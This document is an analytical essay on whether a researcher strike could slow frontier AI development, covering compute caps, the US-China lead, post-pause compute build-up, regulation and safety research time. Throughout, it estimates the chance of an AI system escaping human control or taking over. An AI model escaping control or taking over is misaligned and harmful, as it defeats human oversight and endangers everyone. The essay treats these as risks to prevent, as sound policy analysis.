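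Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting capabilities research to 15% of a lab's computing, compared with 64% in their example. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the feedback loop's take-off by a year, which they think is most likely still too little to prevent an AI takeover. They would use that year to put a more durable policy in place. The cap would be expected to achieve more than a short delay at one company, because it would last much longer than six weeks and presumably bind every leading lab. Even so, the difference between a year and a few days suggests that strikers should focus more on limiting research computing than on delaying the next run.

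A ceiling on pretraining alone would have a similar weakness. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but he acknowledges that a perplexity limit would miss advances made outside pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would help, but less than other ways of pacing.

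### The most careful lab may be the one that stops

People who fear a catastrophe often choose employers who take the fear seriously. Anthropic's staff signed the July letter on pacing at about three times the rate of OpenAI's and five times the rate of Google DeepMind's. If 30% of Anthropic's researchers went on strike and researchers at the other labs joined in proportion to their signing rates, about 10% would strike at OpenAI and 6% at DeepMind. In the simple model of lost research, with a = 0.5, Anthropic would lose ten days of progress during a 60-day strike, OpenAI three and DeepMind two.

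A week's difference hardly matters, but a long pause at only one lab could increase the danger. Suppose three labs are equally likely to build the first AI system capable of escaping human control. The chance that it escapes is 20% if the most careful lab builds it, 40% if the second does and 60% if the third does, so the overall risk is 40%. If the most careful lab drops out and the other two remain equally likely to be first, the risk rises to 50%. The pause would then increase the overall risk unless it also cut the risk at the other two labs by at least a fifth. IFP, an American think tank that assessed the July letter, advises policymakers to avoid measures that put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. Strikers would have the same reason to avoid them.

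The other labs might well slow down too. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Rivals can also learn from a leader by hiring its staff, copying its algorithms or training on its models' answers (distillation). If the leader stops, they have less to copy. There seems to be no good estimate of how much the American labs depend on one another in this way, but there is one for China.

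### If every American lab stops

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) estimated in August that Chinese labs were four to eight months behind American ones. It also estimated that they would need about a year to catch up if American labs halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. If the gap has been steady, this implies that Chinese labs working alone would advance at a third to two-thirds of their present speed.

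| Source | Date | Who trails, and by how much | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commenter on the May pledge | 2026 | Labs such as xAI, by two to five months | None stated |
| Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | China, by four to eight months | "Raw capabilities", with no test named |
| A reply to Mo Abu Baker | November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, by six months | Score on an index of many benchmarks |
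| Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym | November 2026 | American rivals, rarely by more than a few months; Chinese models, rarely by more than 6 to 12 | None stated |

The estimates for China roughly agree, but only the Kimi estimate has a stated measure. It compares released models, so American labs may have been further ahead with unreleased ones. On these figures, a six-month pause at every American lab would probably shrink the US lead, while a two-year pause would eliminate it.

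Losing some of the lead might not matter much. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. At that rate, an American lab whose Chinese rival had caught up could rebuild a six-month lead in about seven months. The argument would be weaker if China pooled its computing power or if export controls on chips failed, and Parrack considers both possibilities. Parrack is also discussing slower research, not a complete halt.

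A pause could help protect the American lead, because American labs cannot yet keep out a determined foreign government and China might steal a new model soon after it is trained. Anthropic argues that closing gaps in export controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If that is right, better controls could gain more time than a six-month pause would lose. Strikers cannot impose export controls, but they could publicly support them, which would also make it harder to accuse strikers of helping China.

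China's strategy may be to stay a year or two behind the United States at the frontier and win by putting AI into robots, drones and weapons, as Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes. American companies could still compete in those areas during a pause in training, and would have more chips for them.

Lifland and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and that American regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. These are rough guesses from people who already wanted to slow down. Lifland and colleagues also assume that outside assessors would hold each company to a risk limit, and a strike for a simple pause would not provide such assessors.

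### If Chinese labs stop too

An agreement that included China could delay superintelligence by years, or possibly decades. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A strike could not achieve this directly, since Chinese staff would risk prosecution and Western strikers have no leverage over Chinese companies. The US and Chinese governments would have to make a deal, and each would need a way to check that the other was complying. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company can evade almost any limit on research by using unmonitored chips.

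A long pause creates its own danger, because computing power could build up and labs could use it all at once when the pause ended. Lifland and colleagues warn that this could make AI advance extremely fast after an international agreement broke down. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) likewise thinks that halting AI progress and resuming it later in a worse position would be a blunder.

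Computing time cannot be stored, since a chip that sits idle in February doesn't do twice as much work in March. But chips and untested ideas would accumulate during a pause. If computing power kept growing by 180% a year, labs would have about two-thirds more of it after six months. A training run that would have taken 90 days before the pause would then take 54. Alternatively, a lab could spend the full 90 days training a much bigger model and skip the intermediate one, whose failures might have served as a warning.

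A pause is not necessarily worse than no pause, because without one the labs would have had the same chips on the same date and six more months of research. The risk is that the labs would catch up quickly after the pause, leaving little time to react between one model and the next. Strikers could reduce this risk by asking for a training limit that rises gradually after the pause instead of ending on a fixed day.

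wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, has the opposite fear. On this view, AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter" in which funding dries up and superintelligence may never arrive. wolajacy considers that worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because everyone alive would eventually die without it. Both fears cannot come fully true, since companies that lose their funding will not be stockpiling chips. Short pauses, at least, do not seem to frighten investors much. Anthropic went public in November 2026, a few months after it had paused some of its training.

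### If no lab stops but the government acts

A strike might lead to a law even if it persuaded no lab to pause. Lifland and colleagues believe the US government could make companies slow down with almost no preparation, for example by requiring them to use all their computing power to serve customers for a time. They see this as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

Leicht expects the government to try to slow AI eventually, but thinks policymakers in a hurry would choose a flawed method because nobody yet knows what slowing it would involve in practice. IFP worries that public anger over AI could produce draconian measures, such as a proposed ban on data centres. A strike that created pressure for a law before anyone had drafted a good one could make a bad law more likely.

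Strikers could also win a law that sounds like what they wanted but slows AI development very little. In IFP's version of pacing, the government would first work out which kinds of automated research were dangerous, then encourage labs to move people and chips out of them if a threshold was crossed. IFP says AI might still improve much faster under this policy than it does today. IFP's immediate proposals include at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a data centre where outsiders can verify what the chips are doing. These would make a later pause easier to enforce but wouldn't delay a training run.

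A strike could also make the government more hostile. President Trump has dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "hoax", and politicians in both parties cite competition with China as a reason to move fast. Lawfare quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who wants to "outrace them in innovation", and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, who warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". A walkout would let opponents say that a few thousand highly paid engineers were handing China the lead. If researchers became associated with that charge, officials might also stop listening to their more modest requests.

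The administration's record is less one-sided than Trump's remark. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its accord on superintelligence recommends measures similar to Anthropic's use of independent evaluators. Strikers who asked for more inspection and more talks with China would be asking the government to go further in a direction it has already taken. They would probably meet less resistance than strikers demanding an immediate halt, but they would also gain less time.

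### What safety researchers could do with the time

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress in capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals, as they stand, would not gain that much time. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano believes AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

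*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to estimate what more safety research would achieve. In the model, a lab divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers, and safety research builds up knowledge that makes a later catastrophe less likely. When the lab moved computing from customers to safety research, and did most of it early, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting risk.

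Cutting capability research as well improved these results by at most one percentage point. The starting risks are assumptions, and the model limits how long any advance can be delayed, so it does not test a pause of several years. But it suggests that strikers should demand computing power for safety research as well as time. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety in August 2026.

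A pause may be most useful after engineers have lost the power to force one by striking. Lifland and colleagues think extra time will be most valuable, and rushing most dangerous, once AI systems can do much of the safety research themselves. They are confident that labs should slow down sharply once AI has fully automated software engineering, which they expect between 2027 and 2030. By then, a strike by engineers may no longer slow the work. Some of them think slowing down now would also clearly help, while others think it would make little difference or help only slightly.

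Mo Abu Baker argues that safety staff should strike too, because unsolved safety problems already hold up the labs. There is some evidence that they do, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed alignment tests and Anthropic delayed pretraining partly to improve alignment. If the people working on those problems walked out, labs that kept to their standards would have to wait longer, while labs willing to lower them could carry on. The strike would therefore slow careful labs most, which is the opposite of what the strikers want.

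A strike would also use up research time. Suppose safety staff strike for two weeks to win a six-month pause. They give up two weeks of research for a chance to gain 26. Counting only research time, the strike is worthwhile if they raise the chance of success by more than about 8 percentage points. That seems possible at a lab whose releases depend on a small safety team, but unlikely at one where managers could skip the safety tests. Even during a strike, the people who monitor AI agents and respond to incidents should probably stay at work, as hospital strikers usually keep emergency departments open.

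### What the companies might do afterwards

A company that had lost one strike would try to avoid losing another. It could hire fewer people who worry about AI, keep sensitive plans from those it already employs, and train more people to do each essential job. Google closed many of its internal mailing lists after the Maven protest. The change in hiring could be the most harmful of these responses, because it would leave fewer people inclined to fail a dangerous model in a safety test or report a problem.

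Screening would be difficult, though, because applicants could hide their concerns. Anthropic would also lose some of the people who choose it for its safety practices, since they might not join a company that had purged its strikers.

A strike would also give a lab more reason to automate research. The leading labs are already trying to do this as fast as they can, so a strike might not speed it up much, but it could make managers less careful. To keep the lab running during the next walkout, they might put a new model to work on research as soon as it finished training, or let more of its code through without human review. Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to prevent labs from using new models for research that soon.

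Strikers could protect themselves by asking for a longer wait before labs use new models for AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a cap on research computing about as good as such a rule or slightly better, and would ideally have both. The rule has an extra advantage for strikers, because a lab that had to rely on older models would need its human researchers for longer, so staff could still threaten to stop work if the company broke its promise.
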